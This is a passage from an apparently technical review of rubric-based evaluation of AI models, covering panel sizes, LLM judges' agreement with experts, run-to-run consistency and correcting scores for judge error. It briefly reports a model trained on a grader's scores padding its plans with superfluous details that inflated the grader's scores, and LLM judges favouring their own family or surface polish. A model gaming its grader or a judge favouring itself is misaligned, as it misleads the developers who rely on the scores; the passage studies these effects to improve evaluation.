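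k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Five graders whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7, independent graders. Adding more graders barely helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 2 here. This calculation assumes that every pair of graders has the same correlation and that all the graders' errors are equally large.

Graders who work separately can still make the same mistakes, because some criteria are hard for all of them. Suppose each grader is right 98% of the time on the easy half of the criteria and 62% of the time on the hard half, or 80% overall. Even if the graders judge each criterion independently, a majority vote of three is right only 83.8% of the time, and a vote of five 85.8%. Condorcet's calculation, which assumes that each grader is 80% accurate on every criterion, gives 89.6% and 94.2%.

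Over the whole set, these graders' errors correlate at about 0.2, so by the formula five of them are equivalent to 2.8 independent graders. Yet their vote is clearly less accurate than that of three independent graders. The formula describes the precision of an average, so evaluators shouldn't use it to predict how often a vote will be right.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent answers a panel's answers are worth, using datasets of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human answers per question. Ten human answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, while nine LLM judges were worth only 2.2 to 2.5. The human figure probably overstates the independence of a real panel, because Kohli drew the answers from the pooled responses to each question. It therefore reflects the difficulty of a question that people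 share, but not the habits of particular people who grade many items.

Dawid–Skene does little to correct errors that graders share, because it assumes that they err independently. On one of Kohli's datasets it was right 70.7% of the time, against 72.0% for a plain majority vote of the same judges. Clearer criteria, fuller context and graders with different training address the causes of shared errors.

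### Spending a budget on items or graders

An evaluator who has a budget for 1,000 grades could have one person grade each of 1,000 items or ten people grade each of 100. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) used a simulator to find which split makes it easiest to detect that one AI model is better than another.

The simulator generates answers for a crowd of people and for two models. Model A's answers follow the same distribution as the people's. Model B's do too, but with random errors added, so A is better by design. The simulator also mixes the two models' answers together, which removes any real difference between them. The researchers then calculate a p-value, the probability that a gap at least as large as the one between A and B would arise in the mixed data. They count the difference as detected if the p-value is 0.05 or lower.

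They fitted the simulator to five datasets and tried budgets of 100 to 50,000 answers. The table gives the smallest budget that was enough to detect the difference when model B's error was fairly large (0.3 on the study's scale). The number in brackets is how many graders per item gave the lowest p-value at that budget.

| Dataset | Original data | Accuracy | Total variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
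| Toxicity | 107,620 social media comments, 17,280 graders | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| DICES | 350 chatbot conversations graded for safety, 123 graders | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| D3code | 4,554 items graded for offensiveness, 4,309 graders | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| JobsQ1 | 2,000 tweets about jobs, five graders each, five possible answers | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| JobsQ3 | The same tweets with another question, 12 possible answers | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

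Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's most common answer matches people's most common answer. Total variation compares the model's full distribution of answers with people's. If 60% of people call a comment toxic and a model does so 70% of the time, the total variation is 0.1.

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) concludes that the usual one to five graders per item are often too few. Measuring by total variation required the smallest budgets, always with far more than ten graders per item. For accuracy, however, one or two graders were best on four of the five datasets. The exception was the dataset whose question had 12 possible answers, where it probably takes many people to establish which answer is the most common.

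Comparing models by accuracy works better with more items. In one simulation with 2,500 answers, model A scored higher than model B 86% of the time with one answer on each of 2,500 items, but only 23% of the time with 250 answers on each of ten items. The two models presumably often tied when there were so few items.

The large numbers of graders are a reason for some caution, because dividing the budgets by them leaves between one and eight items in every total variation entry. Eight comments may be enough to detect the kind of error that the researchers built into model B, but no one would trust a benchmark that small to cover the ways a real model can fail. The bracketed figures are also the best numbers of graders, so smaller numbers may have passed the test too. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked the results on newly collected data.

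The simulator also treats each answer as coming from a different person, although most graders mark many items. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), kept batches of comments together with the people who had graded them. On the Toxicity data, the number of answers needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500, although one grader per item was still the best way to divide them.

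*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also supports grading more items, since grading a set of documents once gave consistently more stable rankings than grading half as many twice. The study compared only one grader per document with two, so it doesn't contradict the finding that very large panels help when the aim is to capture the spread of opinion.

None of these studies tested rubric scores directly. A rubric evaluation usually reports an average, and for an average the error is easy to write down. With N items and K graders per item:

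error variance = (variance between items + variance between graders on one item ÷ K) ÷ N

For a fixed number of grades, this is always lowest with one grader per item, because each new item averages out both kinds of variance. New items cost money, however, particularly if an expert has to write a rubric for each. The best number of graders is then:

K = √((cost of an item ÷ cost of a grade) × (variance between graders ÷ variance between items))

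In HealthBench, physicians' verdicts on the same case have a variance of about 0.11, which leaves a variance of about 0.07 between cases. If a new case costs ten times as much as a grade, the formula gives four graders per case. This holds if each case has its own graders and their errors are independent. If the same panel grades every case, adding cases doesn't remove the effect of the panel's average leniency.

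### A consensus grade or the full distribution

Consensus grades give a leaderboard the single score it needs for each model and show developers who want to fix faults which criteria a response failed. They also suit questions of plain fact, where disagreement is usually a grader's mistake.

On matters of judgment, a consensus grade can hide how much graders disagree. Suppose 60% of physicians would approve of how cautious a response is. A large panel will almost always vote "met", so the response gets full points, the same as one that 95% of physicians would approve of. A model that improved from 60% to 95% approval would gain no points. Averaging the grades or publishing their distribution would show the improvement.

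The distribution of grades from a small panel is only a rough guide to professional opinion. If three of five graders pass a response, the share of all such graders who would pass it could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. If 30 of 50 pass it, the range is about 45% to 74%.

Evaluators should publish every individual verdict alongside the consensus score, with an anonymous code for each grader. Other researchers can then calculate a vote, an average or a Dawid–Skene estimate. Without the codes, they couldn't tell which verdicts came from the same person, so they couldn't estimate each grader's error rates. Evaluators should also choose the consensus rule before they see any model's score, because the choice alone moved the pass rate from 50% to 60% in the example with 400 responses.

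## Using language models as graders

An LLM judge can grade far more work than experts could for the same money. Han and Kim collected 129,770 responses from five LLM judges within 24 hours, for about $237. But a judge that does well on medical answers may do badly on legal memos, and changing the prompt can change its verdicts. Evaluators therefore need to test each judge, with its prompt, on the kind of work it will grade.

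### Qualifying a judge

Researchers call a test of the graders themselves a meta-evaluation. For an LLM judge, it has six steps:

1. Give the judge some outputs that obviously pass or fail, to catch faults in the prompt or the answer format.
2. Have at least two experts independently grade a sample of outputs from several models, under the same instructions as the judge.
3. Compare the judge's agreement with an expert to the agreement between two experts, and count false passes and false fails separately.
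4. Run the judge several times on the same outputs.
5. Grade the same outputs with a judge from another developer.
6. Check whether the judge is more generous than the experts towards models from its own family.

The first step takes almost no effort and can reveal serious faults. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the response asks the user no follow-up questions. Han and Kim wrote a response that consisted entirely of follow-up questions, and both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna marked the criterion as met. Haiku's explanation correctly described the response as failing, so its mistake was in converting that conclusion into a verdict. GPT-6 Luna returned only a score, so its output doesn't show whether it made the same mistake.

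Human experts and LLM graders need identical instructions when their agreement is measured, because they may otherwise apply different standards. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans and used other models to grade them. Their human experts tended to pass a rubric item if the plan addressed it at all. The LLM graders normally withheld credit if the relevant part of the plan broke any of seven general guidelines, such as being specific or cost-efficient. Comparing these grades directly would have measured the difference between the two rules, so the researchers gave the LLM graders the experts' guidelines when they checked agreement.

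A sample for measuring a judge's accuracy needs enough unmet criteria as well as enough met ones. If the judge is right about 90% of the criteria that responses truly meet, an evaluator needs roughly 140 such criteria to estimate that figure to within 5 percentage points. Estimating the judge's accuracy on unmet criteria takes a similar number of those. If models fail only one criterion in ten, a random sample would have to contain about 1,400 verdicts, and more if the judge's errors tend to cluster within tasks. Evaluators can add extra criteria that the judge marked unmet, but they must then weight the met and unmet verdicts by their real shares, or the sample will misstate how often the judge makes each kind of error.

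In the third step, the evaluator should measure the judge's agreement and the experts' agreement in the same way. Suppose three experts and a judge are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently. Two experts will agree on 68% of verdicts, but the judge will agree with the experts' majority verdict 74% of the time, because the majority is right more often than any one expert. An evaluator who compared 74% with 68% would wrongly conclude that the judge was better than the experts.

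### Four comparisons with experts

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) tested three LLM judges for a benchmark of legal and financial questions. Two experts and each judge graded answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 of the questions. In *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), three legal experts graded six models' answers to 50 Chinese legal questions. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that produce spreadsheets, slide decks and other files from material such as blueprints and medical scans. Three experts graded one file or set of files for each of 50 tasks. The table below adds the comparison by Goel and colleagues, who took the majority verdict of three LLM graders. A dash means the study's main text gives no figure.

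| Study | Work graded | LLM judge | Agreement with experts | Kappa with experts | Kappa between experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goel and colleagues | Machine-learning research plans | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet | – | 0.297 | – |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Legal and financial answers | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Macro F1 0.765 | 0.535 | 0.589 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Legal and financial answers | o4-mini | Macro F1 0.801 | 0.603 | 0.589 |
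| Akyürek and colleagues | Legal and financial answers | GPT-4.1 | Macro F1 0.802 | 0.605 | 0.589 |
| Chen and colleagues | Answers to Chinese legal questions | Qwen3.6-27B | 79.4% | 0.589 | – |
| Singh and colleagues | Files from professional tasks | GPT-6 Luna | 96.2% | 0.911 | 0.996 |

The kind of work graded probably explains more of this spread than the choice of judge does. Changing the judge moved kappa by only 0.07 in Akyürek and colleagues' study, while kappa varies by 0.61 across the four studies. However, no study had the same judge grade all four kinds of work, and GPT-6 Luna is much newer than the other judges.

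Rubric criteria differ greatly in how much judgment they need. In *MKA*, each criterion states the expected value, tolerance or property, so a grader can look for it in the file. All three experts gave the same verdict on 99.7% of the criteria. A typical rubric item for a research plan is whether the proposed system would handle a large number of tools without using many more resources. The plan doesn't contain the answer, so two competent researchers may disagree about it until someone builds the system.

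The low kappa for research plans may also reflect a different kind of judgment. The experts both compared pairs of plans and graded rubric items, and Goel and colleagues don't specify in their main text which of these the figure of 0.297 covers. If it covers the paired comparisons, it isn't comparable with the rest of the table.

Singh and colleagues' sampling may have raised their figure. They kept only criteria with weights of 3 to 5, about half of the benchmark, and removed redundant passes from high-scoring tasks. They acknowledge that the result may not hold for minor formatting checks. But pass rates don't explain the gap between this study and the legal one. Chance agreement was about 58% in *MKA* and about 50% in *LEXRUBRIC* (calculated from the published agreement and kappa), so the correction for chance was stricter for the judge that scored higher.

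Some of the disagreement over Chinese legal answers could be due to experts rushing. Chen and colleagues paid each expert about $1.50 per question. Each question required roughly 114 verdicts (six answers, each judged on an average of 19 criteria), some of them on difficult points of law.

A judge's kappa is more informative when compared with the kappa between experts. The judge in *MKA* has the highest kappa in the table, but it falls well short of the experts. It agreed with an expert on 96.2% of criteria, while experts agreed with each other on 99.8%. Singh and colleagues present the judge's rate as 96.4% of the rate between experts. The same figures imply that the judge disagreed with an expert on 3.8% of criteria, about 19 times the 0.2% rate between experts. GDPval's automated grader also agreed with experts less often than they agreed with one another.

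In *PRBench*, by contrast, the two better judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. It is unclear which agreement was higher because the published figures for the experts are inconsistent. With two possible verdicts, macro F1 can't exceed (1 + κ) ÷ 2, which is 0.795 for the experts' reported kappa of 0.589. But Akyürek and colleagues report an expert macro F1 of 0.813, which requires a kappa of at least 0.626. If the macro F1 is right, the experts agreed with each other slightly more than the judges agreed with them.

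### Repeat runs

A judge can't be accurate if its verdict on the same output changes from run to run. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judges three times each with identical prompts and settings, and measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha. The tasks included deciding whether a summary was consistent with its source article and picking the better of two chatbot conversations.

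| Judge | Alpha on summaries | Alpha on conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3-32B gave the same preference in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. When three runs don't all match, at least two of the three pairs of runs differ, so two runs picked at random would differ on at least 25.8% of the conversations.

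Newer judges can be much more consistent on yes-or-no criteria. Han and Kim scored part of their data three times and counted how often two runs of the same judge gave different scores. The table shows how often this happened with the benchmarks' original rubrics.

| Judge | HealthBench criteria (met or not met) | News summaries (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.1% | 6.2% |
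| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.5% | 10.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 8.6% | 24.6% |

The two studies used different tasks, so better models are only one possible reason for the improvement. On a five-point scale, a change from 3 to 4 also counts as a difference, which helps explain the higher figures for summaries.

Haiku was steady partly because Han and Kim ran it at a temperature of 0, which makes a model choose the most probable next word every time instead of sampling from several likely ones. This makes a judge repeatable but doesn't correct its mistakes. When Haldar and Hockenmaier turned sampling off, Qwen3-32B's accuracy, averaged across consistent and inconsistent summaries, was 79.2%, compared with 79.4% for an average sampled run. Taking the majority verdict of three sampled runs raised it to 80.6%, and the other two judges gained about 2.5 points each. Three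 runs cost three times as much as one, so the money may be better spent on a stronger judge.

A judge that rarely contradicts itself can still disagree with other judges. On HealthBench, the alpha among Han and Kim's five judges was only 0.375.

### A second judge and favouritism

Regrading with a second judge shows whether a result depends on the choice of grader. Chen and colleagues regraded all 18 models in their study with GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5. Each ranked the models in nearly the same order as the original judge, with a Kendall correlation of 0.97 to 0.99. The original judge's correlation with the experts was lower, at 0.80, but that comparison covered only six models, which were harder to rank because they all did fairly well. The full set included four older legal models that scored below 18%, while every other model scored above 56%, so almost any judge would have put those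 four at the bottom.

Model judges disagree more when the outputs they compare are closer in quality. In a study by Goel and colleagues, human experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's in 70% of comparisons. On machine-learning goals, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the trained model's plans 80% of the time, GPT-5 62%, and Claude 4 Sonnet 52%. A developer relying on a single judge would have reported a large improvement with Gemini but almost none with Claude.

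Developers who train a model on a grader's scores need a different grader to evaluate it. Goel and colleagues used a copy of their original model as the grader during training, and its scores for the trained model's plans kept rising. Scores from a separate grader, Claude 4 Sonnet, stopped rising after about 120 training steps. The plans had begun to include superfluous details, which may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly. The researchers kept the version from step 100.

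Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs or those of related models. Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose an OpenAI judge to avoid favouring Google's Gemini. They saw no sign that the judge favoured OpenAI either, because GPT-6 Astra came last of the four models they compared. That ranking is weak evidence, since a model can receive undeserved points and still come last.

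The expert-graded sample allows a better test of whether a judge favors models from its own family. Suppose a judge passes 70% of the criteria for a model from its own family and 72% for a rival, while experts pass 66% and 72%. The judge scores its own family's model four points higher than the experts do and scores the rival the same, so its bias is about four points. *PRBench* had the right data for this test. Its judge, o4-mini, came from OpenAI, as did its highest-scoring models, and experts had graded answers by both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Akyürek and colleagues pooled the two models' grades, so their published figures can't show whether the judge graded GPT-5 more leniently.

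Judges from the same developer may also agree with one another too readily. On news summaries, Han and Kim's three Claude judges had an average weighted kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.58 for three small judges from different developers. Two of the Claude judges were larger models, so size could also explain the difference. Either way, agreement among judges from one developer is weaker confirmation than it appears.

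### Plain and elaborate prompts

Elaborate prompts don't reliably improve a judge. Han and Kim gave their five judges each benchmark's own grading guidelines and compared the results with those from published judging prompts. On HealthBench, the plain guidelines produced a macro F1 of 0.681 against the physicians' majority verdicts, compared with 0.619 for HealthBench's official prompt, which asks for an explanation before the verdict. On news summaries, the judges agreed with experts about as well when using a well-known set of prompts that spell out the evaluation steps as when using the plain guidelines (Kendall correlations of 0.506 and 0.501). Han and Kim had not planned to test these differences, so the HealthBench result needs repeating.

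A more complex grading setup is easier to justify when it gives the judge evidence it would otherwise lack. The judge in *MKA* can turn a file into page images and run code on it. Both help with spreadsheets, because a text version would leave out the charts and an image would hide the formulas. Even so, the judge gave some false fails because it read the code of interactive files without running them.

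Goel and colleagues made a smaller change, telling the grader to list a plan's weaknesses before grading each item. They did this because they found that models small enough to run on their own hardware were too lenient. The change made the grader stricter and brought its scores closer to Claude 4 Sonnet's, but this doesn't show that the scores moved closer to experts'. Of the three judges that compared plans, Claude 4 Sonnet was the furthest from the experts in how often it preferred the trained model.

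Frameworks such as *Autorubric* offer optional features, including scored examples and panels of judges. An evaluator can start with the simplest setup, then try these features and keep only those that raise agreement on the expert-graded sample.

### Agreement among judges and correctness

Expert grades are expensive, and agreement among model judges could be a cheaper substitute. If judges from several developers disagree about part of a rubric, its wording may be unclear, and clarifying it might make all of them more accurate. Han and Kim tested this idea with a procedure that used no human grades. They split each rubric into small clauses and found the ones on which the five judges disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those clauses, using the judges' explanations and examples of the disputed outputs. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

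On news summaries, the rewriting raised the judges' alpha by 0.069 without detectably changing their agreement with experts. Rewriting the control clauses left alpha almost unchanged, so choosing the disputed clauses mattered for consensus. The judges agreed with people slightly more with the control rewrites on all three datasets, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

On the other two datasets, the method did not meet the standard Han and Kim had set in advance, a rise in alpha of at least 0.05 with an interval that excluded zero. Alpha rose by 0.027 on ratings of chatbot replies. On HealthBench, it fell by 0.012, and agreement with physicians fell by 0.023, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests. The method had little chance to work on HealthBench because the rewriting changed only 5 of its 34 criteria, covering 15% of the verdicts.

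Consensus among judges can rise without accuracy improving. In an invented example, a rubric has judges grade whether a summary is "relevant". Some lower the score for any minor detail, while others do so only when a main point is missing. The editing model has no information about which reading the experts meant, and its edit specifies the first. The judges now agree with one another, but if the experts meant the second reading, the judges that had been right are now wrong.

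Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreement to find unclear clauses, and using a small set of human grades or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. This seems right, since disagreement is enough to show that a clause is confusing, but deciding its meaning requires evidence of what the experts intended.

Another method, CalibratedRubric, discards the rubric items on which judges disagree. According to Han and Kim's summary, this raised agreement with human grades on *JudgmentBench*. The method may have done better because judges can't settle on the wrong reading of an item that has been discarded. But discarding an item also removes whatever it measured, which may include the judgment and emphasis that experts value.

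Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, found that language-model judges agreed much more closely on how to rank models than on how to score individual responses. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 graded the work of 32 models on 100 writing tasks. Their rankings of the models correlated at 0.99, but the intraclass correlation for individual responses averaged 0.67. The models' average scores ranged from 1.2 to 7.8 out of 10, which made most of them easy to rank. For DeepSeek-R1, the highest-scoring model, the intraclass correlation was 0.38. Some of that drop is expected, because the statistic falls when responses are similar in quality.

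Song and colleagues also argue that judges often agree because they reward the same surface features, such as tidy formatting and a confident tone. In their main example, a model wrote an investment pitch for a company selling after-school tutoring to Chinese schoolchildren. Gemini gave it 9.9 and Claude 9.3, although China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. The researchers then had each judge write down background information on the subject, list its likely biases and draw up its own rubric before grading again. Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7, but Gemini still gave it 9.9.

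Across all of DeepSeek-R1's responses, this procedure lowered the average correlation between judges from 0.64 to 0.43. Song and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that the earlier consensus was shallow. A simpler explanation is that each judge had written a different rubric, and their follow-up experiment supports it. The correlation was 0.22 when judges wrote entirely separate rubrics and 0.54 when they wrote their own criteria under five shared headings. Without human grades, the study can't establish which scores were better. The tutoring example is more persuasive than the averages because a reader can check the ban without trusting any of the judges.

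### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

An evaluator who knows how often a judge errs can estimate the true pass rate. Two figures describe the errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly met criteria that the judge marks as met, and specificity is the share of truly unmet criteria that it marks as not met. The observed pass rate includes correct passes and false ones:

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

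Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, and passes 60% of a model's criteria. Then:

0.60 = 0.70 × true + 0.05 × (1 − true) = 0.05 + 0.65 × true

true = (0.60 − 0.05) ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.85

Solving the first equation for the true rate gives the general formula:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In this example, the judge marked so many met criteria as unmet that a model with a true pass rate of 85% appeared to have a pass rate of 60%.

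The judge also understates improvement. Each point added to the true rate adds only 0.65 points to the observed rate, so a true gain of 10 points appears as 6.5. Even a perfect model would score only 70%. If the error rates are the same for every model, the ranking stays correct. Correcting the scores doesn't make an uncertain gap between two models more certain, because dividing by 0.65 enlarges the gap and its margin of error by the same factor.

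With an accurate judge, the correction is small. Singh and colleagues' judge passed 7.1% of the criteria that experts failed (a specificity of 0.929) and failed 2.1% of those that experts passed (a sensitivity of 0.979). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.3% over all criteria and GPT-6 Astra scored 69.3%. The formula corrects these scores to about 72.9% and 68.5%, which widens the gap from 3.9 points to 4.3.

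For a rubric with penalties, the evaluator has to correct the points instead of the pass rate. If the judge's error rates are the same for all criteria, then:

observed points = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true points + (1 − specificity) × (sum of all points, positive and negative)

This applies before any clipping of negative scores.

### When the correction fails

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is zero for a judge that passes met and unmet criteria equally often. Such a judge's verdicts can't be corrected because they contain no information about which criteria are met. If a judge is only slightly better, small errors in its estimated sensitivity and specificity cause large errors in the corrected rate. Even for the judge in the example, measuring sensitivity on 100 met criteria and specificity on 100 unmet ones would give a corrected rate of 85% with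 a margin of about ±12 points. Reducing the margin to ±5 points would take roughly 550 met criteria.

The judge's error rates must also be the same for every model. Suppose two models both meet 85% of the criteria, but the judge's sensitivity is 0.70 for one and 0.75 for the other, perhaps because the second writes in a style the judge prefers. An evaluator who uses 0.70 for both will get corrected rates of 85% and 91.5%, even though the models perform equally well. Self-preference bias would have this effect, and a judge may also be less accurate when grading models more capable than itself.

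A judge's error rates on one set of criteria may not apply to another. The headline score in *MKA* uses only the criteria that at least one of four earlier models failed to pass reliably. Singh and colleagues note that a few criteria may be in this group because the judge wrongly failed an earlier model. False fails are therefore probably more common in this group than in the expert-graded sample, so using the sample's error rates to correct the headline score would probably give the wrong result.

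Expert errors can also distort the corrected score. Suppose the experts and the judge are each right 90% of the time, independently, and the evaluator tests the judge on a model that meets half of the criteria. Measured against the experts, the judge's sensitivity and specificity both appear to be 0.82. If a later model meets 90% of the criteria, the judge passes 82%, and the correction formula gives (0.82 + 0.82 − 1) ÷ (0.82 + 0.82 − 1), or 100%. The corrected score is 10 points too high, even though the judge and the experts are as accurate as before. This risk is greatest in fields such as law and medicine, where experts often disagree.

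Evaluators can avoid relying on old error rates by having experts regrade a random sample of each new model's answers. They then add the average difference between the experts' verdicts and the judge's to the judge's score for the full set. This is more precise than using the experts' verdicts alone only if the judge is accurate enough. With 200 independent expert verdicts and the weak judge from the first example, the margin of error would be about ±6 points, compared with ±5 for the experts alone. With a judge as accurate as the one in *MKA*, it would be about ±3 points, compared with ±7 for the experts alone.

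## Whether rubric scores keep up as models improve

A model can improve without its rubric score reflecting it. This scoring lag has four main causes. Models may already meet every criterion. The criteria may be based on older answers and reject new ones that are also correct. Graders may be unable to check work beyond their own skill. A fixed LLM judge may be weaker than the models it grades. These causes need different remedies. For example, a better judge won't help if every model already meets every criterion.

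### When models already meet every criterion

Suppose two models write plans for moving a small company's customer records to a new database. The rubric has ten basic criteria of equal weight, such as making a backup first and setting a date for the switch. Model A meets nine but doesn't explain how to undo the move if it fails. Model B meets all ten. It also reports that the old system stores dates in two formats, which would corrupt a quarter of the records, and supplies a script to fix the dates. Model A scores 90% and model B scores 100%, but model B would have scored the same without addressing the date problem.

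A third model that did everything model B did, and also found a security hole in the new system, would tie with model B at 100%. Changing the scoring formula can't break the tie. Under a rule similar to the one Zheng and colleagues use for Chinese medical cases, the first nine criteria would earn no credit, so model A would fall to 0% but the other two would stay at 100%. Harder criteria could separate them. If the evaluator adds ten, and model A meets one of them and model B meets eight, their scores become 50% and 90%, which leaves room for the third model to score higher.

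Badly chosen weights can hide a gain too. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) define failure score retention as the largest share of the points that a response can earn while failing one essential criterion. With ten equally weighted criteria, it is 90%. If an essential step carries only 2 points out of 100, it is 98%, and a model that learns to get that step right gains only 2 points. The researchers found that in 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics, the more essential a criterion was, the fewer points it tended to carry. However, GPT-5.5 decided which criteria were essential by simulating a panel of five experts for each task, so the rubric writers' weights may sometimes have been right.

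This first cause shows up as a set of criteria that all the leading models meet nearly every time. Kappa also tends to fall at such high pass rates, and the drop can be mistaken for careless grading. To test for this cause, an evaluator can have experts compare pairs of full-mark outputs without the rubric. A consistent preference suggests that the rubric is missing a criterion. If the experts have no preference, the task may just be too easy to separate the models.

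Scores on HealthBench Consensus, a version of HealthBench that uses only its recurring criteria, have changed little across recent models. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's pre-release tests, six successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol all score between 94.4 and 96.3, and the newest scores 95.5. A perfect model might not score much higher, because a judge sometimes fails criteria that a response meets.

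*Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025) found a similar ceiling when an LLM judge graded learning activities written by several AI systems. All the systems scored near the maximum on criteria such as inclusivity, and the largest overall gap was less than 7% of the scale. The researchers describe the judge as less discerning than the expert teachers. But the teachers' numerical ratings were also inconclusive, unlike their written comments, so the rubrics were probably part of the problem.

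### When criteria describe older answers

A medical rubric from 2024 might give 5 points for recommending the drug that guidelines preferred at the time. If the guidelines change in 2026, a newer model that recommends the new drug loses the 5 points, while an older model that recommends the old one keeps them. A stronger model can also lose points when the facts haven't changed, if it finds a different method from the one the rubric's author had in mind.

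A criterion is suspect if newer models fail it more often than older ones while doing better on the rest of the rubric. It may still be sound, because newer models do get worse at some things. Evaluators can check by asking experts who haven't seen the criterion whether the failed responses are correct. They can also check the rubric before any newer model exists by having several experts answer the task in their own way and grading their answers. If a correct answer fails a criterion, that criterion is too narrow.

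Asking a language model to find such criteria is less dependable. Aich and colleagues started with 60 expert-written rubrics and had a language model make damaged copies, each with one kind of fault. They then showed 480 damaged copies and the 60 originals to Claude Opus 4.8, which had to name the fault or answer "none". It was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound. A statistical classifier that used 17 measurements of each rubric identified 75% of the faults, but it often confused rigid criteria with irrelevant ones. The classifier also compared each damaged rubric with its original, but an evaluator with an ageing rubric has no faultless version for comparison.

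### When graders can't check the work

A rubric for a mathematical proof might give 10 points if "the argument for the main lemma is complete". A grader who can't follow the argument has to guess, perhaps from how carefully the proof is laid out. An older model's flawed proof and a newer model's correct one may then both get the points.

One sign that graders aren't keeping up is that their written reasons mention organisation and tone more than content. Another is that they answer "cannot assess" more often as models improve. Growing disagreement can also be a sign, but it isn't enough by itself, because experts disagree about borderline outputs even when they understand them well. A direct test is to plant errors in strong outputs and count how many the graders find, then repeat the test with more time, a specialist's help or software that can check the work. If the count rises, the graders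 had been missing errors. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), which uses a language model to compare rubrics, notes that the model may likewise misjudge responses it can't verify, such as complex code, and suggests running the code as a remedy.

Graders can recognise that a model has improved even if they aren't as good as it is. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a comparison in which physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians then compared these with answers from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in total. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the older models and the physicians' answers. They also found that it less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for needed context.

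This is good evidence that expert grades can keep rising after a model writes better answers than experts do, at least for common health questions. A physician can notice that an answer includes a warning they would have forgotten. It is weaker evidence that physicians would catch a mistake they would have made themselves. OpenAI also ran the comparison on its own product, and some of the preference may have been for fuller or more polished answers.

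### When the judge is weaker than the model

Suppose a criterion requires "the correct dose for a patient with poor kidney function" but doesn't state the dose. A new model gives the right, reduced dose, but the judge recognizes only the standard dose as correct, so it marks the criterion as not met. The same judge had passed an older model that gave the standard dose. This problem may be easy to fix, unlike a limit on human skill, because a stronger judge is often available.

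One sign that models have overtaken the judge is a plateau among the best models that disappears when experts or a newer judge grade the same outputs. An evaluator can test for this by regrading stored outputs from an older and a newer model. Suppose the old judge gave them 60% and 64%. If a new judge gives them 66% and 78%, and experts find a similar gap on a sample, most of the gain was missing from the old scores. If the new judge gives them 66% and 70%, it is only more lenient. The expert check is needed because the new judge could have widened the gap by favouring the newer model's style. Even a judge that makes the same errors with every model understates gains somewhat, so a small gap isn't proof that the models have overtaken the judge.

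Published comparisons show that changing the judge can move scores by more than the gap between good models. Song and colleagues report the average scores of 32 models across three judges, and the standard deviation between the judges' averages. The models ranked second to fifth averaged between 6.62 and 6.83 out of 10. That range of 0.21 points is smaller than the standard deviation for any of the four, which was 0.28 to 0.42. The standard deviation was 0.63 for the top model and only 0.09 for the bottom one, but it was about 0.3 for three of the other four weakest models, so the judges' averages diverged on some weak work too.

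A better prompt may not make up for a weak judge. In an experiment by Rao and Callison-Burch, changing the judge's model family made more difference than changing the settings of a Gemini or GPT judge, and no setting compensated for the weakest judge. They ran each configuration only once, so some of the variation could be chance. Neither study had an old and a new judge regrade successive generations of models and compared the results with expert verdicts, so the evidence that an outdated judge has hidden a real gain is indirect.

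A weak judge can grade a strong model accurately if the criterion contains the answer. *EvoLM* (2026) trained a model to write rubrics that help a small judge tell better responses from worse ones. Criteria that were only a label fell from 21.9% of the total to 0.3%, while those naming a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. The researchers explain that the judge then has to match concrete details, which small models do more reliably than judging overall quality.

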